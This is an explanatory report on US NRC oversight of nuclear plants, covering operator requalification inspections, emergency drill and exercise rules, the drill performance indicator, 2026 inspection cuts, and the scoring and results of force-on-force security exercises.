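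At the six-crew plant, the third failure brings the rate to exactly 50 percent, which produces a White finding and meets the condition for a wider training inspection. That inspection follows a separate procedure, IP 41500. A new version of the procedure replaced the 1995 one on 15 January 2026, according to the NRC's *Inspection Manual Change Notice 26-001* (2026).

The NRC runs an examination itself when it has lost confidence in the licensee's own. No failure rate is among its reasons for doing so, which makes sense because an examination that fails half of a licensee's crews is at least finding their weaknesses.

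But the examples leave out lenient marking. If a licensee wrote a sound test and its evaluators then passed crews that should have failed, the finding would be Green, and the failure rate could stay low. The list isn't exhaustive, so a regional manager worried about the marking could still ask for an NRC examination, but nothing on the list would prompt that request unless someone made an allegation.

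Outsiders also can't easily judge how often plants reach any of these thresholds. The NRC collects failure rates site by site, but gives no national rate in the inspection procedure or the technical basis. Without one, readers can't tell whether a plant where 10 percent of operators fail is typical, unusually weak or unusually strict.

### The agreement with the Institute

The NRC shares oversight of training with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations under a formal agreement. Under the 2022 version, which the NRC quotes in its technical basis, the NRC inspects how effective training is, as necessary, by looking at performance. When the Institute finds a deficiency, it pursues the correction, and the NRC intervenes only if it must do so to fulfil its legal duty to protect public health and safety.

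The agreement helps explain why inspectors concentrate on examination results and on operators' errors in the plant. It keeps two bodies from pursuing the same problem, and the Institute may well learn of weaknesses sooner because it follows low-level trends in the plants' own records. The drawback is that correcting a weakness in training can be left largely to the licensee and the Institute, which is the industry's own body.

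### What changed in 2026

In February 2026 the NRC's staff proposed cutting back the operator inspections as part of the wider reduction in oversight. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) contains four main changes to Inspection Procedure 71111.11:

- Inspectors no longer have to carry out separate control-room observations.
- The number of training and examination observations falls by half.
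- A resident inspector may replace one of the two regional inspectors on the two-yearly team, for work that doesn't need an examiner's skills.
- The team watches less of the operating test and reviews less examination material, simulator testing and medical paperwork.

The Commission approved the changes on 25 March 2026 in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). It altered the staff's plans for some other inspections but not the operator proposals. The full programme inspection still takes place every two years. If hours are cut in proportion to the number of observations, the time set aside for watching operators would fall from 32 hours a year to 8.

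The staff also proposed abolishing a separate inspection of plant modifications and moving part of it into the operator procedure, because a modification can change what operators see on their panels.

The staff's reason for dropping the control-room observations is that resident inspectors already see operators at work during other inspections. This is plausible because the residents are at the plant every day, but an inspector who has come to check a valve may follow the crew's communication and handling of alarms less closely than one who has come to watch the crew.

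To justify the narrower two-yearly inspection, the NRC staff cited inspection data and operating experience in which performance issues "have not been identified in this area". If the examinations are sound, that is a good reason to check them less often. However, the NRC would discover unsound examinations through its inspectors' review of test questions and marking, and the new programme includes less of that review.

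The staff also relied on broader trends. Over 25 years, the yearly number of accident precursors, which are faults or events that bring a plant closer to core damage, fell by about 60 percent. Since 2020, plants have had about half as many scrams, or rapid reactor shutdowns, per year as in the first five years of the oversight process. The staff credited improvements such as plant modifications, better maintenance and additional equipment. These trends support inspecting equipment less, but they are weaker evidence about operators. As real emergencies become rarer, examinations provide a larger share of the evidence about how a crew would handle one.

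The staff themselves acknowledged that scaling back requalification inspections could make them seem less important, and that less inspection overall could delay the discovery of early signs of decline. The Commission told the staff to train resident inspectors for the specialist work they are taking on, and noted that the staff could adjust the programme again if safety performance declined significantly.

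A second part of the March decision may affect the failure-rate thresholds. The Commission approved a stricter standard for recording any Green finding, which will generally require some actual impact, such as safety equipment that doesn't work. It isn't obvious how this applies to crews that fail on a simulator, where nothing in the plant has broken. The NRC issued new editions of both the requalification grading process and its technical basis on 30 April, according to its *Inspection Manual Change Notice 26-016* (2026). They were still current on 28 August, according to the NRC's *Inspection Manual Table of Contents* (2026). The thresholds for grading a finding now are the ones in those editions, not those in the 2019 and 2025 texts.

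The NRC's staff plan to assess the revised oversight programme by December 2028. The Commission has told them to review the agreement with the Institute after that. For now, then, the division of work stays the same, even as the NRC's share of the checking shrinks.

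## Emergency drills, announced and unannounced

Section 50.47 of the NRC's regulations sets 16 standards for emergency plans. Appendix E to Part 50 adds detail, including how often the licensee must practise its plan.

### The first hour

Every plant has emergency action levels, which are conditions agreed in advance, such as a certain radiation reading or the loss of all electric power. When the plant reaches one, the shift must declare the matching class of emergency: an unusual event, an alert, a site area emergency or a general emergency. A general emergency, the most serious class, means that radioactive material could escape beyond the site.

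Under Appendix E, the licensee must be able to classify an event within 15 minutes of the indications becoming available to the operators, and to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring it. The first 15 minutes start when the indications are available, even if nobody has noticed them. A senior reactor operator who takes 14 minutes for each step meets both limits and notifies the county 28 minutes after the indications became available. The licensee must notify the NRC within an hour of the declaration.

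In a general emergency, the licensee also recommends what the public should do, usually evacuate certain areas or stay indoors, but state and local officials decide. Within the emergency planning zone, which now extends about 10 miles around a large reactor, protective action starts promptly once the licensee declares a general emergency, without waiting for radiation readings outside the fence. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, points out that evacuation carries its own risks, so the recommendation still has to be right.

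When a plant declares an alert or a higher emergency class, on-call staff go to its emergency centres. Engineers advise the control room from one centre and repair teams work from another. A third, the emergency operations facility, is normally 10 to 25 miles from the reactor, and its staff take over the recommendations and the calls to the authorities.

Each plant's emergency plan sets how soon the on-call staff must arrive, typically within 60 minutes for the first group and 90 for the rest. The public-comment draft of the NRC's *NUREG-0654/FEMA-REP-1, Rev.2* described such times as a model for licensees to consider, so a tester has to look up the times in each plant's own plan.

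### Drills and evaluated exercises

Drills develop and maintain particular skills, while exercises evaluate a major part of the emergency response. In a drill, a supervisor may stop the action to teach, and the players may try several solutions to a problem. In an evaluated exercise, the players must work without coaching. A controller who prompts a player can spoil the result, and the NRC has given its inspectors separate guidance on judging prompts.

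The licensee must hold an exercise of its onsite emergency plan every two years, usually together with the state and counties. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluates the offsite response. A tabletop discussion does not count as such an exercise, according to FEMA (2016). Between exercises the licensee runs drills, at least one of which must combine several of the main functions, such as classification, notification and accident assessment.

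The rules on scenarios used to make exercises predictable. NUREG-0654, the guidance that the NRC and FEMA wrote together, called in its 1980 edition for every exercise to simulate a release that required a response from the authorities outside the plant. Players could therefore assume that a release was coming. The NRC's *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011) changed this. Over each eight-year cycle, the exercises must now include:

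- an armed attack or other hostile action against the plant;
- an event with no release, or one too small to require protecting the public;
- an event that starts as a site area or general emergency, or escalates to one quickly;
- the strategies for coping after an explosion or fire destroys a large area of the plant;
- outside responders working together with the plant's own staff.

An exercise can cover more than one of these. Minnesota runs its hostile-action exercise with or without a release. The Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *Exercise Requirements* adds objectives for it that an ordinary accident exercise would not test, such as setting up an incident command post and controlling traffic.

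The scenario has to be physically believable, or the players will learn to respond to the script. Under NRC guidance, reviewers check that a simulated release doesn't begin before the failures that cause it, and that field readings fit the wind direction and the plume's travel time. Repairs should take as long as they would in a real emergency, including the time workers need to be briefed, put on protective clothing and find their tools. Without these delays, a repair team could stop a release in minutes when it would really take an hour, and the staff recommending protective action would never face the harder decision that a longer release requires.

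After the exercise, the licensee must hold a formal critique and correct the weaknesses it identifies. NRC inspectors judge this critique as well as the exercise, according to the agency's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026). A weakness that the licensee identifies and corrects itself does not normally become a finding, which gives its own evaluators a reason to be frank. FEMA must brief the participants within 48 hours of an exercise held for its continued approval of their plans. It may require a remedial exercise to correct deficiencies, under a regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile.

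### What has to be a surprise

Neither Section 50.47 nor Appendix E requires a licensee to keep the time of an exercise secret or to hold one at night. The closest requirement is in Appendix E, which says scenarios must give reasonable assurance that participants won't act on what earlier drills have conditioned them to expect. A licensee can meet that requirement by varying the events, even if everyone knows the date.

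The 1980 edition of NUREG-0654, a guidance document, said that some exercises or drills "should be unannounced". It also advised each organization to provide for starting one exercise between 6 p.m. and midnight and another between midnight and 6 a.m. In NRC guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, and a licensee may propose another way of meeting the standard.

The current edition, the NRC's *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (2019), incorporates four earlier supplements and was meant to be simpler to use. Its criteria cover a programme's overall capabilities. The NRC and FEMA moved material they thought too detailed into FEMA's manual and removed most criteria that only repeated a regulation (FEMA, 2020). Someone planning a surprise test of county staff should therefore start with FEMA's *Radiological Emergency Preparedness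 Program Manual* (2023), which is written for state, local, tribal and territorial governments.

The plant's emergency plan is the most important document for the licensee's staff. The licensee has to follow its plan, so a recommendation becomes binding once the licensee writes it into the plan. If the plan requires an unannounced call-in at night every two years, a licensee that misses one has not followed its plan. A neighbouring plant whose plan has no such requirement may lawfully hold all its drills on weekday mornings.

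The time of a drill matters because most of the emergency response organization works office hours. At 10 a.m. on a Tuesday, many of its members can walk to their posts. At 2 a.m. they are asleep at home, and a small shift may have to respond alone for an hour.

### A call-in drill at two in the morning

Licensees write their own call-in procedures. The following example drill takes place at the imaginary plant from the simulator chapter. The plant's plan requires it to fill 24 emergency positions, 14 within 60 minutes of an alert and the other ten within 90.

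The drill coordinator picks the night and tells as few people as possible. The security supervisor has to know so that the gate guards expect the arrivals. The shift manager also has to know, and can call off the drill if the real plant needs attention. The on-call staff know only that this is their duty week. Even an unannounced drill therefore tests people who have agreed to keep a phone nearby and stay within reach of the plant.

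At 2:10 a.m. a drill controller hands the shift's communicator a card stating that the plant has declared an alert. The communicator has to start the automatic calling system himself, because this is the first step that can go wrong and the drill would not test it if the coordinator started the system from her office.

The message says that this is a drill and tells people to report. Each person who answers states whether they are fit for duty, including whether they have been drinking, and gives an expected arrival time. The system records when it placed each call and when someone answered. If a person doesn't answer or isn't fit, it calls the next qualified person for that position.

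Badge readers log when people enter the site, but that time is too early to use as the result because staff may still need to collect a radiation dosimeter, walk to the centre and be briefed. A controller in each centre records the time when every position has a qualified person ready to work. The emergency operations facility is outside the fence, so it needs its own sign-in sheet.

By 3:10 a.m., 19 people have arrived, five more than the first deadline requires, but they fill only 13 of the 14 positions. Nobody is there to estimate radiation doses outside the plant, because the person on duty slept through the call and the next person on the list, who lives 70 minutes away, isn't ready until 3:24. The coordinator records a failure because the extra arrivals, such as a second repair supervisor, can't calculate where the plume is going.

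The licensee then has to find the cause. The specialist slept through one call, but the more serious problem is that the only other qualified person nearby could not have arrived within the 60-minute limit. Reminding people to turn up their phones would not fix that. The licensee needs to qualify someone who lives closer, or change the duty roster, and then repeat the drill on another night with different people on call.

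In some call-in drills, people answer the phone and say how long they would take to reach the plant, without travelling there. This is cheaper, safer on icy roads and good enough for finding wrong phone numbers, but the arrival times are only estimates. A plant that relies on telephone drills needs an occasional drill in which people actually drive in.

The call-out system failed in a real emergency at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina in June 2010. Fire-suppression gas discharged by mistake in the building that houses the emergency diesel generators, and the shift declared an alert. Its workers did not know how to operate the computer system for calling in staff from home, so the emergency centres opened later than the plan allowed. The NRC issued a White finding. The correction had to reach the people who start the calls, because better phone lists or more staff on call at home would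 not have helped.

### The drill and exercise performance indicator

Each licensee reports to the NRC how often its staff make the three urgent decisions correctly. The rules for counting come from NEI 99-02, a guideline from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. They have a long history: the edition from NEI (2001) already incorporated a stock of NRC-approved answers to questions about them. The indicator covers the latest eight quarters:

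Indicator = 100 × (classifications, notifications and recommendations that were accurate and on time) ÷ (all opportunities to make them)

Staff have 15 minutes each for classification and notification, and usually 15 minutes to develop a recommendation. Opportunities to assess this work come from drills, exercises, simulator sessions and real emergencies. The licensee decides beforehand which practice sessions will count, so that it can't leave out the ones that go badly.

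A score of 90 percent or more is Green, 70 to just under 90 is White, and below 70 is Yellow, with no Red band. NRC staff planned to begin reviewing the agency's indicators one by one in January 2026, so anyone grading a real plant should check that these long-standing thresholds still apply.

A companion indicator records how many key staff have taken part in a suitable drill or exercise over the same period. It shows whether they are getting practice but does not measure how well they performed.

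The main indicator's weakness is that it adds unlike decisions together. Suppose the imaginary plant has these results over eight quarters:

| Decision | Opportunities | Accurate and on time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying the event | 50 | 49 | 98% |
| Notifying the authorities | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| First recommendation to the public | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Revised recommendation after the wind shifts | 10 | 1 | 10% |
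| All decisions | 120 | 110 | 91.7% |

The indicator is Green even though, in nine of ten cases, the plant's staff failed to recommend protection for the people newly in the path of the plume. It would still be Green, at exactly 90 percent, if they had also gotten the tenth case and one more classification wrong.

Crews practice the easy decisions most often. They classify events and fill in notification forms in one simulator session after another, but practicing a revised recommendation after a wind shift usually takes a longer drill with more people. A licensee could therefore raise its score by counting more routine sessions, without getting any better at revising recommendations.

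The critique should reveal the problem even though the indicator doesn't. Nine similar failures are a weakness that the licensee must correct under Appendix E, whatever its overall score. Drill evaluators would benefit from keeping the table as well as the total.

The national record is hard to interpret for the same reason. According to the NRC, every performance indicator that left Green at any American plant between 2015 and 2024 concerned plant transients, so no licensee's drill score fell below 90 percent in those ten years. Emergency staff may have been that good, or the indicator may have been too coarse to pick out a plant with a serious weakness in one area. The NRC's staff had planned to develop a new set of indicators, but gave up on a wholesale revision soon after starting, when meetings with the industry persuaded them that it wouldn't bring the expected benefits.

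### What changed in 2026, and what may change

The NRC cut emergency preparedness more deeply than any other part of its baseline inspection programme. Its Commission approved that cut in March, but the changes to the emergency rules were still proposals when the agency published them in July.

| Subject | Before | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of emergency preparedness | 144 hours a year per site | 63 hours, a cut of 56 percent | Adopted |
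| Inspection of drills, plan changes and upkeep of the programme | Every year | Every two years | Adopted |
| Recording a Green finding | A broader test of whether a problem was more than minor | An actual effect on the ability to carry out the most important emergency functions | Adopted |
| Performance-based emergency rules | Small modular and other non-traditional reactors | Open to every reactor, as an option | Proposed |
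| Exercise before a new reactor starts | Within two years before certain milestones | No fixed period; a neighbouring reactor's exercise may count | Proposed |
| Review of the programme by people not responsible for it | Required | Dropped, except for yearly reviews of the licensee's dealings with state and local governments | Proposed |
| Emergency planning zone | About 10 miles for a large reactor | Generally 2 to 10 miles; the site boundary for reactors under 300 megawatts of heat | Proposed |

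The two-yearly exercise inspection remains, and under the procedure in force since 1 July 2026 it takes 80 to 85 hours, or a little over 40 a year. If the 63-hour total includes it, inspectors have about 22 hours a year left at each site for everything else in the subject, including ordinary drills, staffing and checks of the indicators. Inspectors need not visit a centralised emergency facility during an exercise if they have already inspected it in the same period. This avoids repeat inspections where several plants share a facility, but the next exercise there may involve a different plant's staff.

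The new standard for findings still focuses on the main functions, so a repeated failure to revise recommendations after a wind shift should still qualify, as should a plant's inability to staff its centres. A badly designed drill programme might not, because its effect on a real response is harder to demonstrate. The official who reviewed the staff's paper for the NRC's Region III refused to concur. The paper mentions a formal dissent over the new standard, but the NRC has not made the dissent or its reply public.

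As with operator requalification, the staff argued that their data showed no significant problems. Jeremy Groom, then acting head of the NRC's reactor regulation office, said in a video for staff that these programmes were mature and produced few findings because licensees had largely taken control of them, according to Nilsen in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (CNN, March 2026).

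Critics in the same article distrusted that reliance on licensees. Allison MacFarlane, a former NRC chair, recalled that Japan's regulators had effectively let the Fukushima plant police itself before the 2011 disaster. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said that President Trump's executive orders had broken the NRC's independence. An unnamed NRC staff member did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident, but told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant problems the plants had missed. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, said that a reduction was not wrong in itself, but that the agency had to evaluate whether it had done the right thing.

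None of the critics named an emergency-preparedness failure that the old programme caught and the new one would miss, and such an example would strengthen their case considerably. The NRC's evidence is also incomplete, because it rests on few findings and ten years of Green indicators, and the worked example shows how much a Green indicator can fail to show.

The proposed rule makes this gap more important. The NRC wants to stop requiring independent reviews of the whole emergency programme because it considers them redundant with its own oversight. But it has just cut that oversight by more than half, partly because of how well licensees manage their programmes. Either cut might be reasonable alone, but each relies on a check that the other reduces.

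Another proposal could make surprise drills easier to drop. A licensee now needs the NRC's approval before making any change that reduces the effectiveness of its emergency plan. The proposal would limit that test to the most important standards (classification, notification, assessment, protective action, staffing and facilities), which do not include exercises. A plant whose plan includes an unannounced night drill could probably remove it from the plan without approval, since no regulation requires one, unless the NRC treated the drill as part of staffing.

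The NRC justifies the smaller planning zones by arguing that newer accident studies show that the 10-mile distance is conservative, and that a predetermined evacuation can do more harm than good. Emergency plans would still have to cover action beyond the zone where needed. But a reactor whose zone ends at its fence would no longer need FEMA's findings on surrounding communities' plans, and those communities would probably take part in fewer federally evaluated exercises.

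The performance-based option extends a framework from the NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023). A large plant that chose it would have more freedom to organise its response and would depend more on drills and exercises to show that the response works. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh told reporters in July that he was aiming for the Commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One*. Until a final rule takes effect, licensees must keep to the existing exercise cycle, the independent reviews and any requirements for night drills in their own plans.

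## Running and scoring a force-on-force exercise

A force-on-force exercise tests whether a plant's guards could stop an armed attack. A mock adversary force tries to reach safety equipment and simulate destroying it, the guards try to prevent this, and NRC inspectors judge the outcome. Some emergency exercises also simulate an armed attack, but they test how the plant's staff and the authorities cope with one. The NRC publishes the stages of the force-on-force inspection, the result categories and the national totals, but withholds the detailed procedure, the attack scenarios and the details of each plant's findings.

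### How strong the attackers are

The design basis threat limits how strong the mock attackers can be, because the licensee has no legal duty to defeat a stronger force. A power plant must guard against radiological sabotage, in which attackers damage the core or the spent fuel and may release radiation. Two fuel factories, in Virginia and Tennessee, must also guard against theft because they handle highly enriched uranium.

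In 2005 Congress ordered the NRC to revise its definition of the attacker that plant guards must prepare for. The factors the agency had to consider, listed in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, include the attacks of 11 September 2001, help for the attackers from several plant employees, and the adequacy of emergency planning for the public nearby. The NRC did not have to adopt every factor it considered, and it keeps the resulting details secret, so outsiders can't judge how the defined attacker compares with a real one.

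### What the guards have to save

The attackers win by disabling a complete target set. In a much simplified example, a reactor stays cool as long as either of two pumps runs or an operator opens a certain valve by hand. Its target set consists of the two pumps and the operator's action. The attackers must defeat all three, because the guards can protect the core by saving any one of them. The definition of a target set includes the word "smallest" for this reason.

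A real plant has more than one target set, and inspectors score each exercise on the set they selected for it. The definition also disregards rescue by "extraordinary actions" by operators, so a licensee can't argue that a combination of equipment needs no protection because a resourceful crew might improvise a solution.

An ordinary, planned operator action counts. If the action is turning a valve, the exercise can show that the guards kept the route to it clear, but not that the operator would find the valve and turn it correctly. The individual tasks in the operating test check that. If the licensee has never tested that task, part of its defence relies on the assumption that the operator can do it.

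### The three-year cycle

Section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to evaluate security at least once every three years, and the evaluation must include force-on-force exercises. They must simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves room for safety limits. Under the same section of the U.S. Code, the NRC must:

- reduce conflicts of interest that could influence the result;
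- make sure the licensee corrects any material defect in the guards' performance;
- report to two congressional committees every year, in a classified and an unclassified version.

The NRC may suspend an evaluation that would compromise security at a facility under a heightened threat.

The exercises are older than the statute. According to a 2026 background account by NRC staff for the Commission, the NRC suspended them after the September 2001 attacks while it reviewed its security programme, and relaunched them in a new form in November 2004. The agency later drew partly on its evaluations of these exercises when it rewrote its security rules in *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009).

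The number of exercises in each inspection fell from three to two in 2014. To make up for the lost exercise, inspectors began observing one of the licensee's own exercises. The seventh three-year cycle ended in 2025.

### Planning week

In 2025 the force-on-force inspection took two separate weeks on site, after preparation in the office. King (2026), the NRC's executive director for operations, put the nominal effort at 393 hours in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*. That is about four times the 96 hours the NRC budgeted for its inspection of operator requalification, which takes place every two years.

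During the first week, inspectors tour the site, read the written protective strategy, and check the number and positions of the defenders. They then run tabletop drills, talking through attacks with the licensee's staff over a mock-up of the plant. These discussions also cover the roles of police and emergency planning officials because, as the NRC describes the live exercise, outside help takes no direct part in it.

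The inspectors use what they have learned to write scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses in the strategy, with advice from serving members of the US Special Operations Command. At the end of the week they give the scenarios to the mock adversary force, an industry-managed team that works under NRC oversight. The team turns each scenario into a detailed description of its mission, which the inspectors must approve.

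### The interval

The licensee receives the approved accounts and has two weeks to prepare. Its planners draw up a table of the exercise's events and another for the controllers, who act as referees. They also work out how to simulate anything that cannot be done for real. Meanwhile, the mock attackers rehearse.

The licensee may also challenge a scenario during this period as unrealistic, too vague or beyond the design basis threat. This is a useful check on the inspectors, since an attack outside the legal limits would test the guards on something they have no duty to defeat. But it also gives the licensee a reason to argue for an easier exercise. From 2027 the interval will be three weeks, a change the NRC made after outside feedback.

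### Exercise week

One of the main safety problems is keeping the guards in the exercise separate from those protecting the plant with real weapons. An armed guard on duty must never mistake a mock attacker for a real one, or a real attacker for part of the exercise.

The players carry weapons that fire blanks and are fitted with lasers, and sensors on the other players register a hit when a laser beam strikes them. The NRC supplies this equipment for its own exercises through an agreement with the Department of Energy, which developed the standard for testing and calibrating it. The NRC looked into letting licensees use their own equipment but found that it varied too much in safety and capability.

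Lasers can't simulate explosives, so when the attackers use a mock charge, a controller has to tell the players what it has done. Controllers also stop the action if someone is in danger. An exercise depends on controllers almost as much as on the players, because a controller who wrongly declares a guard dead or announces a breach too early can change who wins.

The inspectors run two exercises because a single one can end quickly, follow one narrow line of attack and leave most of the guards with little to do. According to King, it can also give too much weight to its simulated parts. Because the people and equipment are already on site, a second exercise costs relatively little.

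After the exercise, the licensee critiques its own performance, and inspectors judge both the performance and the critique. They check that the licensee has entered each deficiency in its corrective action programme. If a weakness is significant, the licensee must put temporary measures in place where needed while it works out permanent ones.

### The licensee's own drills and exercises

Under Appendix B to Part 73 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), guards with a role in the response take part in a tactical response drill every quarter and a licensee-run force-on-force exercise every year. These are in addition to the two exercises every three years, which alone would give guards little practice. Only section VI of the appendix applies to power reactors, according to the copy on FindLaw.

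A tactical response drill can cover one part of the strategy, such as getting to assigned positions, while the yearly exercise combines the parts. Over three years, each guard does 12 drills and three exercises. A guard may well complete all of them without ever being in an exercise the NRC runs, because only one guard force takes part in those.

The drills and exercises make up the licensee's performance evaluation programme. The NRC's *Training and Qualification of Security Personnel at Nuclear Power Reactor Facilities* describes acceptable ways to design one. In 2025 inspectors checked whether the licensee's scenarios were realistic and challenging, with credible tactics and target sets and minimal artificiality. Anyone scheduling drills should check the current intervals, since the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) is a proposed revision of the security regulations.

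### Four possible results

The NRC's annual report for 2025 lists four possible results for an exercise. It is effective if the licensee shows that it can carry out its protective strategy in line with its approved plans and the NRC's requirements, and ineffective if the licensee fails to show this. It is marginal if the attackers disable part of the target set before the guards stop them from disabling all of it. It is indeterminate if something abnormal skewed the exercise so badly that nobody can tell how it would have ended.

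For the simplified reactor with two pumps and a valve, the categories would probably work like this:

| What happens in the exercise | Result |
|---|---|
| Guards follow the plan and stop the attackers before they disable anything | Effective |
| Attackers disable one pump, and the guards then stop them | Marginal |
| Attackers disable both pumps and prevent the operator from opening the valve | Ineffective |
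| Guards stop the attackers by a method that is outside their plan and decides the outcome | Indeterminate |
| A controller's serious mistake decides the outcome | Indeterminate |

The NRC's definitions of the results have not been entirely consistent. The background paper from NRC staff has no marginal category and ties the other definitions more directly to the target set. In that paper, an exercise is ineffective if the attackers disable every component of the selected set, and effective if the strategy protects the set. An exercise in which the defenders lost a single pump would presumably still count as effective. Anyone comparing results from different years, or from a licensee's own exercises, first needs to know which definitions the evaluators used.

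The categories also determine what the evaluators need to record. They should note when each element was lost, when the guards stopped the attack, and every departure from the plan, every pause and every controller's ruling that a player disputed. Without that record, they may know which side won but not which of the four results occurred.

### When guards win outside their plan

Guards can stop the attack and still not earn a clear win. Suppose the plan tells a guard to hold a certain post. He hears a colleague on the radio, leaves without orders and happens to run into the attackers, whom he stops. Both pumps survive, but the inspectors still don't know whether the plan would have worked, because the guards didn't carry it out. On another night, a different guard with the same training would have stayed at the post.

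The guard may also have won only because it was an exercise, for example by crossing open ground he would never have crossed under real fire.

The NRC is testing the protective strategy, which includes the positions, the barriers, the training and the guards' ability to use them together. If the guards win because one of them improvised, the result is good evidence of that guard's initiative but weak evidence about the strategy, which has to work for every shift. A simulator crew, by contrast, gets credit when one operator catches another's mistake, because operators are trained to check each other.

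Real attackers won't follow a script, so a guard who sees the plan failing should improvise. If evaluators treated every improvised success as a failure, guards might learn to follow the plan even when it isn't working. Rating these successes indeterminate partly avoids this problem, because an indeterminate result doesn't count against the licensee as an ineffective one does. If the guard's idea was good, the licensee can add it to the plan and train everyone to use it, and the same move could then count towards an effective result.

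If guards abandon the plan and lose the whole target set, the exercise would ordinarily be rated ineffective, because they have neither protected the plant nor shown that the strategy works.

### The results from 2018 to 2025

In 2025 the NRC carried out 18 force-on-force inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a fuel factory. They included 33 completed exercises, of which 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. The NRC cancelled three more exercises, two because of bad weather and one because federal appropriations had lapsed. The lapse and an unplanned outage also delayed the River Bend plant's inspection until early 2026.

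The number of ineffective exercises has stayed between zero and two a year:

| Year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective exercises | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

All eight must have happened at power plants, because they led to Green findings and the NRC doesn't give colours to findings at fuel factories.

The pandemic explains the two zeros. It led the NRC to suspend the exercises soon after March 2020 and, from August, to use smaller drills instead. *Summary of Key Observations and Lessons-Learned*, by NRC branch chief Ruffin, describes these drills as checks on specific elements of the strategy. Inspectors gave them no result, so a plant that took one could not be recorded as having an ineffective exercise. Licensees could also ask the NRC for quick exemptions from their own drills and exercises.

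Testing was still reduced in 2021. Twelve plants had one exercise each instead of two, and six had only the limited drills. According to the NRC, inspectors in those drills didn't assess the supervisors and alarm stations that direct the guards, or the use of cameras and intrusion detectors. The one ineffective result in 2021 therefore came from far fewer exercises than the one in 2023. The NRC's outcome table for 2021 also lists more exercises than the agency says it held, so its count of effective exercises is unreliable.

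Full results are available for the four years after that:

| Year | Completed | Effective | Indeterminate | Marginal | Ineffective | Share effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 34 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| 2023 | 35 | 33 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 94% |
| 2024 | 38 | 34 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 89% |
| 2025 | 33 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 91% |

The 2022 row covers only power plants. The NRC separately reported two exercises at a fuel factory that year, one effective and one indeterminate. It had none scheduled there in 2023, and the 2024 and 2025 rows each include two exercises at a fuel factory.

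In 2024, unlike the years before and after, the NRC rated no exercises ineffective, but four were indeterminate. The share of effective exercises was slightly lower than in 2025, when two were ineffective. Over the four years, seven exercises were indeterminate and five were ineffective, so the ineffective count alone leaves out the larger group.

The count also leaves out weaknesses that inspectors found in exercises the guards won or elsewhere in the inspection. Force-on-force inspections at power plants led to ten findings in 2024, when no exercise was ineffective, and five in 2025.

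A Green rating means that an ineffective exercise is of "very low" significance, which is harder to accept when the attackers may have simulated the loss of a whole target set. The rating makes more sense as a decision about what the regulator should do next, but outsiders can learn almost nothing from it about how badly the guards lost.

### What is artificial about an exercise

In a force-on-force exercise, the guards know roughly when the attack will come, and everyone knows that nobody will die. Weapons and explosives are simulated. Leaves that a bullet would pass through can block a laser beam, so a bush may protect a participant better than it would in a real attack. Safety rules restrict how people move, and time-outs interrupt the fighting. A pause may let tired guards recover and think, or it may take away an advantage they had just gained. The NRC also cancelled two exercises in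 2025 because of bad weather, which real attackers may prefer.

According to King, time-outs and simulations can skew the guards' performance, and the labels "effective" and "ineffective" have encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. As part of a wider redesign in 2026, the staff used this argument to propose that an ineffective exercise alone should no longer lead to a finding.

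The argument has some force, but it applies to wins as well as losses, because a time-out can also help the guards. A regulator that distrusts the two ineffective results of 2025 because of artificiality should be equally cautious about the 30 effective ones. The NRC also already has a category, indeterminate, for exercises that artificiality spoiled. When inspectors call a result ineffective instead, they have judged that the guards' performance decided it. They could be wrong, but that is a reason to examine the particular case.

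NRC staff think the exercises are useful despite their artificiality. In their background paper, they say that the number of weaknesses has fallen over time but that exercises still reveal some that inspectors can't readily see in security plans. The example they give publicly is friendly fire. After watching exercises, inspectors advised licensees on how guards move and identify targets, to make them less likely to shoot each other. A plan can give two guards sensible positions without showing that one will run through the other's line of fire on the way to his post.

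In 2025, inspectors completed 27 reviews of security training, 22 of target sets and 53 of changes to security plans at power plants, and made no findings in any of them. Two force-on-force exercises that year were nevertheless ineffective. The reviews weren't necessarily at the same plants, so this doesn't prove that they missed those particular weaknesses. But a regulator relying only on these three kinds of review would have recorded no problems.

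Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. The best evidence for the NRC's view would be a list of the weaknesses that only an exercise exposed, but the NRC can't publish that list without helping potential attackers.

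## Advance notice, leaked answers and who marks the test

A licensee now learns the date of its NRC-run mock attack up to two years ahead, compared with three months at most in 2004.

When the NRC relaunched the exercises in 2004, its staff recommended 8 to 12 weeks' notice. They thought longer notice might give a less accurate picture of the guards' typical readiness, according to the NRC's *Proposed Revision to the Notification Process for Force-on-Force Inspections* (2015). The Commission agreed, but told the staff to consider later whether to lengthen the notice period.

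By 2015 the NRC staff wanted to give 9 to 15 months' notice. Over three inspection cycles, the short notice had caused clashes with plant outages, deliveries and training, partly because the exercise dates weren't in the system the NRC used to plan its other inspections. With more warning, licensees could budget better, keep guards within their working-hour limits and borrow controllers from other plants. If bad weather forced a postponement, the NRC could hardly discuss new dates with the licensee without revealing the new date too early.

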